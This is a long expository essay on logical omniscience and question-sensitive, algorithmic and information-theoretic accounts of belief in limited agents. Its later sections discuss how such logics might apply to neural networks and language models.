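1. Take any choice that raises "Is the code prime?", such as the bet. It also raises "What is the code?".
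2. Suppose one option is worse than another in every world where the code is prime. Then it is worse in every world where the code is 107.
3. Chip therefore avoids that option, and turns down the bet.
4. So he behaves exactly like someone who believes that the code is prime, relative to "Is the code prime?".

Hoek adds that if an agent's beliefs give it all the dispositions that go with a further belief, it has that belief too. He calls this the Duck Principle, after the saying about things that quack like a duck. The principle implies that Chip believes the code is prime.

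### A web of questions

The argument about Chip is an instance of a general constraint. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question entails a complete answer to the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", and "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?". Hoek derives two constraints on belief states from his account of action:

- *Closure under parthood.* If an agent believes A relative to Q, and A entails an answer B to some part of Q, the agent also believes B relative to that part.
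- *Partial closure under conjunction.* If an agent believes A relative to Q and B relative to a part of Q, it believes "A and B" relative to Q.

Together these mean that a view on a question determines the view on each of its parts. They also connect questions that merely overlap. "What are the capitals of Europe?" and "What are the capitals of Asia?" share the part about Turkey and Russia, so an agent can't believe that Turkey's capital is Istanbul when thinking about Europe and Ankara when thinking about Asia. A new belief can spread through a chain of overlapping questions, which is why Hoek describes a belief state as a web.

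Yalcin imposes no such constraints between questions. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, notes that on Yalcin's account someone can believe "A and B" in answer to a combined question without believing A in answer to the question about A alone. The two models therefore treat Chip differently:

| Chip believes that the code is 107 relative to | Must he believe that it is prime relative to | Yalcin | Hoek |
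|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code 107? | Is the code prime? | no | no |
| What is the code? | What is the code? | yes | yes |
| What is the code? | Is the code prime? | no | yes |

Hoek's constraints are somewhat intuitive, because it would be odd to believe that today is 13 March and have no view on the month. But the constraints bring back some of the closure that the theory was meant to avoid.

### Beliefs that fail to combine

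Hoek describes Mandy, a criminology student in Arizona, who guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. Someone then asks about Detroit, and she realises that the city alone had more than 200, which she knew all along. The classical model implies that she believed from the start that Michigan had more than 200 murders. On Hoek's model, she believed this about Detroit but not about Michigan, which is possible because neither question is part of the other.

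The story is based on an experiment Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick reported in 2002. One group of Arizona students estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit, and their median answer was 200. Another group estimated the number in Michigan, with a median of 100. The experiment shows that a question's wording can make people leave out relevant information, which is the pattern Hoek wants to explain. It doesn't show that any one student held both views, because different students answered the two questions.

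Mandy can also have inconsistent beliefs. Suppose she believes that Detroit had over 200 murders, and someone tells her that Michigan had only 120, which she accepts without thinking of Detroit. Hoek's model predicts that she will rely on the figure of 120 in choices about Michigan and on the figure of over 200 in choices about Detroit. Under the model, she still can't believe a contradiction in answer to a single question.

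### Why deduction is useful

Hoek argues that deduction is useful, even if it only produces conclusions that an agent's information already contains, because it makes that information usable in more choices. Suppose Mandy considers for the first time, as a single question, how many murders there were in Detroit and how many in Michigan. This adds no information, but she now has a view on the combined question, and it must include her belief that Detroit had more than 200. Since Detroit is in Michigan, every remaining answer gives Michigan more than 200 as well. By closure under parthood, she now also believes this when the question is about Michigan alone.

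The change can save her money. Say that a place had a low figure if it had 200 murders or fewer. Before she makes the connection, Mandy might accept two bets:

- She wins $20 if Michigan's figure is low and loses $10 if it isn't.
- She wins $1 if Detroit's figure isn't low and loses $100 if it is.

If both figures are high, she loses $9. If Michigan's is high and Detroit's is low, she loses $110. If both are low, she loses $80. Detroit's figure can't exceed Michigan's, so she loses in every possible case. Once she considers the two questions together, she won't accept both bets.

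The difficult part may be finding the right question. Hoek discusses a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Kate and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? The answer is yes, but in a study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, 86 per cent of participants thought that the information didn't settle it. One can find the answer by asking whether Kate is married. If she is, then Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person. If she isn't, then she is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married. We learn nothing new about Kate by noting that she is either married or unmarried, but doing so makes the answer obvious.

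Other questions are hard because the agent lacks a concept, as King William did, or because they are too big. London taxi drivers spend three to four years learning to combine detailed knowledge of the city into routes, and studies have found that successful trainees develop a larger posterior hippocampus. An agent with unlimited capacity could have a view on every question, which would make it logically omniscient again. Suppose it believes A relative to Q, and A entails B, which answers another question R. Its view on Q and R combined has to exclude every world that A excludes, so that view entails B. Since R is part of the combined question, the agent also believes B relative to R. In Hoek's model, then, an agent can miss a consequence of its beliefs only if it has no view on some question.

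### Questions in a group

If a question can bring out the consequences of one person's beliefs, someone else can ask it. Hoek and Bradley (2022), in *Million dollar questions*, argue that asking such questions is a large part of group deliberation. Standard models treat deliberation as an exchange of information, so in these models only someone with information that others lack can contribute.

In one of their examples, Jane is leaving for a holiday with Phil and isn't sure that she has everything. Phil, who hasn't seen her pack, asks about her toothpaste, her passport and her phone, and at the last question she realises that she left the phone charging upstairs. Jane already knew where the phone was, but hadn't considered that together with whether she had everything. Phil's question makes her form a view on both at once, and that view has to include the fact that the phone is upstairs.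 An ordinary probability function can't describe her earlier state, in which she might be more than 90 per cent sure that the phone was upstairs and still think there was a 30 per cent chance that she had everything with her.

The order and choice of questions can also affect what someone concludes. Alice believes a party will be a disaster if Darian and Gerry both come, and she knows that both are coming. She also believes it will be great fun if Fiona brings her new puppy, and she expects Fiona to do so. These beliefs conflict, but Alice hasn't noticed. If Bob asks about Gerry, she concludes that they should stay at home, and if he asks about the puppy, she concludes that they should go. Hoek and Bradley point out that someone who knows Alice's beliefs well enough could steer her in either direction without lying to her or needing her trust. The example shows that the model allows this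 kind of influence, but it doesn't show how often people succeed at it.

### What the bank card still gets wrong

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal's *Idle Questions* (2024), a reply to Hoek, argues that question-sensitive accounts of belief still attribute far too many beliefs to agents. In this and their shorter paper, they object to several kinds of closure. Some affect only Hoek's web, but three also affect Yalcin's model.

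#### Answers to one question

Suppose Chip believes that the code is 107 relative to "What is the code?".

1. "The code is prime" is a partial answer to the same question, because it is the union of 168 of its cells.
2. Every world where the code is 107 is a world where it is prime.
3. By the rule for belief, Chip therefore believes that the code is prime relative to "What is the code?".

The same argument implies that Chip believes the code is the 28th prime, and that it is a twin prime, meaning that it differs by two from another prime (109). Yet Chip may know the code by heart, understand what a prime is and be wondering whether 107 is one. Earlier counterexamples by the philosopher Richard Teague involved people who lacked a concept or weren't paying attention, but neither is true of Chip.

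Yalcin's model doesn't require Chip to have any view on "Is the code prime?", so it allows that he may fail to answer when asked. But it still ascribes to him a belief that the code is prime, relative to "What is the code?", and it is difficult to say what this belief is if he can't use it to answer whether the code is prime. Hoek's model is stricter, because closure under parthood requires Chip to also believe that the code is prime relative to "Is the code prime?". If he doesn't, then he doesn't believe that the code is 107 relative to "What is the code?", even if he recites it to a bank teller without hesitation.

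#### Necessary answers

Since 107 is prime in every possible world, the question "Is 107 prime?" has only one cell, so the model counts "107 is prime" and "107 is either prime or composite" as the same answer. If Chip believes, relative to this question, that 107 is prime or composite, he also believes that it is prime. More generally, an agent with any view on a question believes every necessarily true answer to it.

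Hoek suggests that his model lets us "begin to see, faintly" why someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing that there are infinitely many primes, because the axioms don't mention primes. But "Are there infinitely many primes?" has only one cell, so on his model everyone who believes anything would have the right answer.

#### Equivalent questions

Suppose someone lists all the three-digit primes: 101, 103, 107 and so on. "Is the code on this list?" and "Is the code a three-digit prime?" divide the worlds in the same way, so they are the same partition. Chip can see that 107 is on the list without realising that the numbers on the list are primes. The model can't represent this, because in it the two questions are the same question and have the same answer.

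### The phone booth again

Partial closure under conjunction causes a problem for the example Hoek started with. In the phone booth, Juliet has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", since she believes that it begins with 212-529. If someone asked her there whether it ends in 6300, she would presumably say yes, so she also believes that it does relative to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?". The second question is part of the first, so partial closure implies, as Kipper and colleagues point out, that she believes the whole number relative to the first and should be able to dial it.

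Hoek describes Juliet's question in the booth as "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" This doesn't help, because that question includes "Does it end in 6300?", so any view Juliet has on the last four digits must include 6300.

### Possible replies

Neither Hoek nor Yalcin appears to have published a reply to these objections. Kipper and colleagues consider three defences on Hoek's behalf and reject all of them.

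One could say that Chip believes that the code is prime but doesn't believe that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. That is an odd thing to say about someone who understands the sentence. The reply also fails when the number itself matters to him, for example if he is deciding whether to change the code to a prime for security reasons. And a defender of the classical model could use the same reply, so it is unclear why we would need questions.

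A second defence adds impossible worlds, such as worlds where 107 isn't prime, so that Chip can leave them open. But if anything we can describe happens in some impossible world, there are also worlds where it is 5 July but not July. "What month is it?" is then no longer part of "What is the date?", and Hoek's constraints no longer apply to anything.

Alternatively, Hoek could give up the two constraints and allow any set of question-answer pairs. But he derives the constraints from his principle linking belief to action, so he would have to give up that principle too. (He might be able to drop only the second constraint, since the critics accept that his proof of it relies on a questionable assumption.) A belief state made of unrelated pairs would also fail to explain the driver's belief about the moose and the golf ball. And the objection about equivalent questions would remain, because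 it follows from treating questions and answers as sets of worlds.

That last point also applies to Yalcin, and it is the strongest reason to think that questions alone won't solve the problem of omniscience. The critics propose tying belief to an agent's circumstances and the algorithms it uses. Teague, in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, adds that a version of the closure problem also arises for attitudes like wondering.

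### Fragmented agents

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo explain failures like Juliet's without changing what people believe. They describe an agent as fragmented, meaning that different information is available to it under different conditions. Their example, which Hoek retells with a sphinx, is that most English speakers can spell "dreamt" but struggle to think of an English word ending in "-mt". In simplified form, the model is a table:

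| Condition | Is the information that "dreamt" ends in "-mt" available? |
|---|---|
| writing the word "dreamt" | yes |
| trying to think of a word that ends in "-mt" | no |

Elga and Rayo call this an access table. In the full version, each condition has its own credence function, which assigns probabilities to propositions. Kipper and colleagues explain that, on this account, it is appropriate to ascribe a full belief to an agent if the belief and the table predict similar enough behaviour. The conditions can include stress or loud music as well as questions.

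Hoek objects that this makes beliefs too unreliable to explain what people do. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, we don't expect her to do it only when special conditions activate the belief. A fragmented agent can also believe a proposition in one fragment and its negation in another, which Hoek's web rules out. Kipper and colleagues respond to the charge of unreliability by comparing beliefs to the flammability of a match. A match doesn't light without oxygen, but it is still useful to know that matches are flammable. This seems to be a good defence of conditions in general, but we can predict little from an access table unless we know in advance which conditions matter.

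The table doesn't solve Chip's problem either. Each row contains an ordinary credence function, so the information available under any one condition is closed under entailment. If Chip is certain that the code is 107 when he reads it off the card, he is also certain under that condition that it is prime. Elga and Rayo's model also marks which inferences are obvious under each condition, but Kipper and colleagues conclude that the model still keeps something close to the closure they reject.

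### Belief as a best guess

Some philosophers use questions for a different purpose. They hold that belief is weak, meaning that one can believe something without being sure of it or even thinking it more likely than not. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) gives the example of someone drawing a marble at random from an urn with 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. It seems reasonable to think that the marble is blue if the question is "What colour is the marble?", but that it isn't blue if the question is "Is the marble blue or not?"

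His model selects a belief as follows:

1. Take the complete answers to the question. If one of them is more than *t* times as probable as each of the others, the agent believes it.
2. If none is, compare answers that combine two cells, then three, and so on, until one wins. Answers compete only with others of the same size, and only if they group neighbours in the order of probability.
3. The agent believes everything that follows from the winning answer.

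The threshold *t* measures the agent's caution. With *t* = 1, blue wins the colour question, since 0.45 is more than 0.30. "Not blue" wins the yes-or-no question by 0.55 to 0.45. With *t* = 1.5, blue no longer wins the colour question, because 0.45 is exactly 1.5 times 0.30, not more. "Blue or green" has probability 0.75, and its nearest rival, "green or red", has 0.45. Since 0.75 is more than 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, the cautious agent believes that the marble is blue or green.

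Mandelkern gives a similar case in which Susie has 450 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 550 other people have one each. People would say no if asked whether Susie will win, but would say Susie if asked who will win. He notes that this might be a mistake about probabilities. If it isn't, the case is a problem for Hoek's web, because "Will Susie win?" is part of "Who will win?" and closure under parthood requires the same answer to both. Yalcin's model allows the answers to differ because it places no constraints between questions.

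Weak belief doesn't help with omniscience, and in one respect it attributes more beliefs than Yalcin's or Hoek's accounts do. Given a body of evidence and a question, Jovićević counts everything that follows from the winning answer as a belief, including propositions that have nothing to do with the question. If the winning answer is that Chip's code is 107, Chip believes that the code is prime and believes every theorem of arithmetic.

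### Where the link breaks

Mandy's total information, meaning the worlds her beliefs together ruled out, was the same before and after she thought of Detroit, but she had the right view about Michigan only afterwards. To describe her, we need to know which questions she has a view on as well as which worlds her beliefs rule out. So if belief is question-sensitive, we can't infer which questions an agent has settled from its total information alone. Hoek's account allows this inference for the parts of any question on which the agent has a view, but Yalcin's does not. Weak belief blocks the inference in another way, because even the agent's answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on how finely the current question divides the possibilities.

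Relative to a single question, the cells that an agent leaves open still determine every answer it believes, however hard the answer is to work out. But Chip can know that the code is 107, consider whether it is prime and still not know, because he hasn't tried dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. A partition can't represent those divisions.

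## How does the cost of working out an answer enter the model?

Yalcin measures the cost of a question by the number of bits needed to represent it, which leaves out the time needed to work out an answer. The chess player's question about a forced checkmate takes far fewer bits than the question of what the position is, but only the second can be answered at a glance. Kipper and colleagues point out that the player may fail to answer the checkmate question even with a correct procedure such as minimax, which works back from the ends of all possible continuations, assuming that both sides play their best moves.

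An agent can therefore be limited by how fine its representation is, by how much time it has to compute, or by both. More time would not have helped King William III form a view about nuclear war, whereas the chess player lacks only time. Partitions can describe William's limitation but not the chess player's.

### Implicit belief, explicit belief and awareness

Computer scientists who build knowledge bases, the stores of facts that a program reasons from, need a notion of belief that a program can compute. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separates what an agent actually believes from what follows from its beliefs. In a simple version, the explicit beliefs are the sentences on a list, and the implicit beliefs are everything one can derive from it. Chip explicitly believes that his code is 107 but only implicitly believes that it is prime. The classical model still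 works as a description of implicit belief, but this distinction doesn't show which implicit beliefs an agent can use. A bare list also leaves out the driver's belief that a moose is larger than a golf ball.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a filter in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, a paper from 1985. Each agent has an awareness set, which is a set of sentences, and:

the agent explicitly knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world it considers possible and φ is in its awareness set.

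Much of this literature is about knowledge rather than belief, but the difference matters little here. A common way to choose the set is to start with the simple sentences the agent has thought of and add every sentence built from them. This works for Stalnaker's detective, who has overlooked the chauffeur.

The awareness filter can count an answer as explicit knowledge even when the person can't work it out. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, describe two students who have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. One of them can't finish the proof because she isn't thinking of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. But the answer follows from facts she has learned, so she knows it implicitly, and the question mentions it, so she is aware of it.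 By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore knows the answer explicitly.

Kubono and Tojo's solution is to treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in sentences she is unaware of. The student has missed the intermediate step that two angles in the diagram add up to 60 degrees, so she can't tell the actual world from one where that step is false. In that world the proof fails, so even a perfect reasoner could not rule out a further world where the angle isn't 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge now requires the answer to hold in every world along such chains, so the student doesn't explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees.

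This still doesn't help with chess, which Kubono and Tojo set aside. In their logic, an agent explicitly knows every logical consequence of anything it explicitly knows, as long as it is aware of the simple sentences in that consequence. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* has a similar limit. Its logic counts an agent as ignorant of whether a statement is true if the agent doesn't grasp the statement's topic, but the chess player grasps every topic involved.

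### Algorithms and levels of effort

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, put the computation itself into the model. An agent's state consists of its data, d, and an algorithm, A. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Then:

the agent explicitly knows φ if and only if A(φ, d) = "Yes".

"No" means the agent doesn't know φ to be true, not that φ is false. "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows φ. The algorithm has to finish within one round, so longer calculations stretch over several rounds. If a round lasts two minutes, the chess player's algorithm may return "?" now and "Yes" many rounds later, with the same position on the board. The model can also describe a blackjack expert and a novice who have seen the same cards, since they have the same data but different algorithms.

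Halpern and colleagues make the algorithm an agent uses part of the agent's state, because an agent can have access to an algorithm that gives the right answer without knowing the answer. Suppose one program always prints "Yes" and another always prints "No". One of them is right about any given statement, but we wouldn't say that a person who can run both knows the answer, because they don't know which program to trust. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm for a statement φ sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent's information establishes φ and "No" only when it doesn't. Even an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound by this definition. They suggest that expertise consists in returning "?" less often.

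Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience completely, but Halpern and colleagues note that it has no interesting properties of its own unless we constrain the algorithms. Halpern and Pucella make the same point with a theorem in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. For any finite list of statements, one can use awareness sets, algorithms or impossible worlds to build a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. So these logics can describe any pattern of knowledge that Chip might show, but they explain it only if we have an independent reason to give him a particular awareness set or algorithm.

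The approaches differ when Chip is unsure. Suppose he thinks that 107 is probably prime. An awareness model assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and 107 is prime in every possible world, so its probability of being prime is 1. Halpern and Pucella suggest using impossible worlds here. If an agent cares whether each of k numbers is prime, the model can start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of "prime" and "not prime". All but one of these are impossible, and the agent rules them out as it calculates. This works for a short list of numbers, but in general it is hard to say which impossible worlds to include.

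Another approach ranks beliefs by the effort needed to reach them. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018), level 0 contains only what is written in the knowledge base, and each further level adds conclusions drawn from the level below. If each level allows one more division into cases, a reasoner can solve the puzzle about Jack, Kate and George at level 1 but not at level 0, because the solution requires one division, into the two cases for Kate.

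A level limits reasoning in a way that people can understand and explain. One could instead stop an ordinary reasoning program after a minute, but then its beliefs would depend on the speed of the computer. Ideally, low levels take little computation and still cover most everyday problems. Schwering (2017) built a working system on this principle in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*. The system's logic is decidable even with quantifiers, and tractable without them.

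### Belief as a disposition to run an algorithm

Kipper and colleagues combine algorithms with the link between belief and action that Hoek used. In their view, to believe φ is to be disposed, in normal circumstances, to run an algorithm that leads one to act on the relevant information in time. The formal version has four ingredients:

- C(φ, w) is the set of worlds with normal circumstances for the belief φ, as judged from world w. They can cover the wording of a question, the agent's stress or the noise in the room.
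- A decision problem ⟨O, t⟩ is a set of options O and a time limit t.
- αᵥ is the algorithm the agent uses in world v. If it doesn't choose an option by time t, the agent does nothing.
- info(φ) is the information that someone who believes φ acts on.

Info(φ) is usually more than φ itself. If a bank teller asks Chip for his code, in some possible worlds the code is 107 but the teller is a thief, and a false number would be the better reply. Info(φ) can therefore include facts about the context, such as that the teller is honest.

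An option is weakly dominated, given some information, if another option is at least as good in every world that fits the information and better in some of them. The definition is then:

an agent believes φ at w if and only if, for every v in C(φ, w) and every decision problem ⟨O, t⟩ that it faces in v, αᵥ(O, t) is not an option that is weakly dominated given info(φ).

Doing nothing must count as an option, or an agent that never managed to choose anything would believe everything. Suppose a chess player with two minutes left can win a prize by correctly saying whether there is a forced mate, and there is one. Saying "yes" is better than silence in every world where there is a forced mate. If the player doesn't finish searching in time and so says nothing, the player doesn't believe there is a forced mate, provided that such time pressure counts as normal.

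In the classical model, belief in φ brings belief in ψ whenever every φ-world is a ψ-world. Kipper and colleagues require two things before one belief guarantees the other:

1. info(φ) ⊆ info(ψ), and
2. C(ψ, w) ⊆ C(φ, w).

The condition on circumstances blocks closure, including the forms that question-sensitive belief could not avoid. Chip believes that his code is on the list of three-digit primes only if he quickly says "yes" when asked whether it is on the list. He believes that it is a three-digit prime only if he quickly says "yes" when asked whether it is one. The two statements are true in the same worlds, but Chip may have a fast algorithm for answering only one of the questions. The same applies to necessary truths. Chip doesn't believe that 107 is prime if he has no method that gives "yes" in the time allowed.

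### Does the account predict too little?

The classical model explained the driver's belief about the moose with no extra assumptions, because the belief followed from others. Kipper and colleagues need another explanation, which is that one algorithm often produces many beliefs. Most people test whether a number is divisible by 6 by checking that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. Someone who does this and believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will also believe that it is divisible by 2, but someone who has memorised the multiples of 6 up to 294 may not.

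We can test this difference with a number that isn't on the memorised list. The two people agree about 294 but may well disagree about 300. A hypothesis about someone's algorithm therefore lets us predict their answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

Without such a hypothesis, however, the definition rules out very little. Context determines both the normal circumstances and info(φ), and so far Kipper and colleagues only suggest constraints on them. If Chip can recite his code at home but can't recall it at the bank, we can say either that he believes it or that he doesn't, depending on whether we count the bank as normal for that belief. The verdict also depends on which decision problems we choose. If the only one were "Is there a forced mate?", a player who says "yes" to everything would count as believing that there is one, so we would have to include others, such as which move to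 play.

The account predicts too little unless we fix the circumstances and the range of choices before we look at the agent's answers. Kipper and colleagues leave open how to extend it to degrees of confidence and which further constraints rationality places on algorithms. For an agent that understands "and", they suggest requiring that its algorithm count "A and B" as true exactly when it counts both A and B as true. That would restore only as much closure as the agent's competence supports.

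### Usable information

Information theory offers a way to put a number on what a limited agent can extract. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, the information that X carries about Y is the reduction in uncertainty about Y when one learns X, with no limit on computation. An encrypted message therefore carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a chosen set V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for each possible answer y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, which is 0 bits for a correct answer given with certainty and 1 bit for a probability of one half. Then:

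- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when they see X.
- H_V(Y | ∅) is the same when they see nothing.
- Usable information is the difference: I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues also require that predictors can ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

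Suppose X consists of two random bits, x₁ and x₂, like the results of two fair coin flips. Y is the answer to "Do they differ?" Without seeing the bits, no predictor can do better than to give each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

A linear predictor multiplies each bit by a weight, adds a constant and turns the resulting score s into a probability that the bits differ. A score of 0 gives one half, and higher scores give more. Because each bit contributes separately,

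s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).

The scores on the left, where the bits are equal, should be low and those on the right should be high, but the two sides always have the same total. Define the margin in favour of the right answer as s when the bits differ and −s when they are equal. The four margins then add up to 0. The penalty is a convex function of the margin, so the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average margin, which is 0. The penalty there is 1 bit, so no linear predictor can do better than ignoring the bits.

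If the predictor can also use the product x₁x₂, it can compute the score c(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½), which equals c/2 if the bits differ and −c/2 if they don't. With c = 10 the average penalty is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as c grows.

| Predictors allowed | Penalty without X | Lowest penalty with X | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| linear, plus the product x₁x₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
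| all (Shannon) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two bits determine the answer in every row, but what a predictor can compute from them depends on which operations it may use.

### How computation creates usable information

Under the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, transforming X without consulting anything else can't increase the information it carries about Y, but it can increase the usable information. If someone computes x₁x₂ in advance and supplies it as a third input, the linear predictor goes from 0 bits of usable information to 1. The two bits already determined the product, but the predictor could not have computed it. Decryption increases usable information in the same way, and so would writing "White can force mate" next to a chess position after a long search. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can benefit for the same reason.

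Usable information can also depend on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, hard for an ordinary computer. If V contains only fast algorithms, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes, even though the Shannon information is the same in both directions. The measure could therefore describe a language model that gets from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not back, although hard arithmetic isn't the cause of that failure.

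Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea by separating what looks random to a limited observer from the structure it can learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, and the number of bits needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy. Time-bounded entropy can be much larger than Shannon entropy. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of k bits into a long string of n bits, which has at most k bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the string's entropy is close to n and its epiplexity is close to constant.

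They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells where each cell switches on or off by a fixed rule based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under every rule, the starting row determines the final row, and the rules are equally short. Yet the models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 as they used more computation.

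In another experiment with rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate rows before predicting the final one. With enough computation, these models did best, probably because they had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. Models that had to predict the final row directly learned a longer description, which probably included the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. So a reasoner with less time to work out an answer may need to store more information.

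Physicists have begun to use similar ideas. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) develops a quantum information theory for computationally limited observers, who cannot compress some states that have almost no entropy for an unlimited observer. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that the difference between what data contain and what a limited observer can extract from them is fundamental.

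### What the two approaches can measure

The logics and the information-theoretic approach both add something to an agent's information to determine which questions it can answer. The logics add an awareness set, an algorithm or a level of effort, and give a yes-or-no result for each statement. They can also describe what agents know about their own knowledge, but applying them to a real agent requires finding out what algorithm it uses. The information-theoretic approach needs a set of predictors and a probability distribution over inputs and answers, and its result is an average over that distribution, measured in bits.

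We can estimate that average from examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples if the set of predictors isn't too rich. The estimate may reflect overfitting if the set is very rich, or miss a real relationship if it is very simple.

Usable information is less suited to single facts. Suppose we want to know whether Chip can tell that 107 is prime. The answer never varies, so a predictor that always outputs "prime" has no penalty even without input, and the usable information is 0 whatever Chip can do. The program that always prints "Yes" raised the same problem. The measure becomes informative only if we ask about many numbers, some prime and some not. Even then, it describes the best predictor in V, which may not be the one Chip uses.

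*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) connects the two approaches by allowing algorithms that make random choices and are sometimes wrong, and treating their answers as evidence. Suppose Chip's quick test labels 90 per cent of primes and 10 per cent of other numbers "prime". When it labels 107 "prime", an observer who can't check should multiply the odds that 107 is prime by nine. But those error rates depend on which numbers we tested him with. If most of the non-primes were even, the 10 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often he would mistake 91 (7 × 13) for a prime.

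## What stands in for possible worlds when the system is a neural network?

Chip's information about his bank card is a set of worlds by stipulation, but a neural network's weights and activations are only lists of numbers. To apply the logics of belief and questions to a network, we must either specify which sets of worlds its states correspond to, or treat the states themselves as bodies of information and study only how they relate to each other. Logicians and computer scientists have tried both approaches.

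### Assigning worlds to network states

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines what it means for a network to encode a set of statements. One of its examples is a network of two neurons, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, a neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, then adds up the results and its bias, a fixed number. Its new value is 1 if the total is at least 0, and otherwise 0. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other.

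| State (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", these are the two states in which the statements A and B have the same truth value. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as pointing sometimes outward and sometimes inward.

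In this network, the state (0, 1) stands for all the possible worlds where A is false and B is true, whatever else is true in them. It works like an information state rather than a single possible world, because a world makes every statement true or false and the network has no neuron for a third statement, C.

To get from single states to the network as a whole, the framework needs three things:

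1. a map from network states to sets of worlds;
2. the set of states that matter, which are the ones the network settles into, cycles through or approaches in the long run;
3. a way of combining the sets of worlds for those states into a single set, which we can call N.

In the example, we combine the sets by taking their union. N then contains the worlds where A and B are both true and the worlds where both are false, which are exactly the worlds where "A and B have the same truth value" is true. The intersection would be empty, since no world makes A both true and false.

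The network encodes a set of statements L if N isn't empty and the statements that follow from L are exactly the ones true throughout N. This is the classical definition of belief with N in place of B, so it also implies logical omniscience. The two-neuron network counts as believing "if A, then B", and also "C or not C" and every theorem of arithmetic that the language can express.

### Answers as evidence about one set of worlds

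Most networks in use take an input and produce an output instead of cycling. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use a different map for these. In one example, two input neurons encode one of four objects, a, b, c or d, and two output neurons indicate whether that object has the properties R₁ and R₂. The outputs are both 1 for a, b and c, and both 0 for d. Each input-output pair describes only one object, so it is compatible with many worlds that differ about the other three. Here we have to take the intersection of these four sets of worlds, which leaves one assignment of the two properties to the four objects.

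This amounts to asking the network every question it can take as input and keeping the worlds in which all its answers are right. Doing the same with a language model, with prompts as inputs, would go wrong, as the Oasis case shows. Suppose a model says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but replies "I don't know" when asked which famous band started there. The second reply rules out no worlds. If the model's other answers place the first gigs of all other famous bands elsewhere, Oasis is the answer to the second question in every world in N, so N settles a question that the model failed to answer.

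If the model instead names the wrong band, no world makes all its answers right, so N is empty. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a network with an empty N as having no beliefs. Under the classical definition, an agent with an empty B believes everything. Neither is a good description of a model that is wrong about one band.

Penalty logic still has models when sentences contradict each other. Each sentence has a weight, and a world that makes the sentence false incurs that weight as a penalty. The worlds with the lowest total penalty count as the models. If "A" has weight 3 and "not A" has weight 1, the best worlds are those where A is true, with a penalty of 1. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes a proof that this logic matches Hopfield networks exactly. These networks settle into states of low "energy", and each one's energy function corresponds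 to a list of weighted sentences. A chatbot isn't a Hopfield network, but penalty logic shows that a contradiction need not make the rest of the information unusable.

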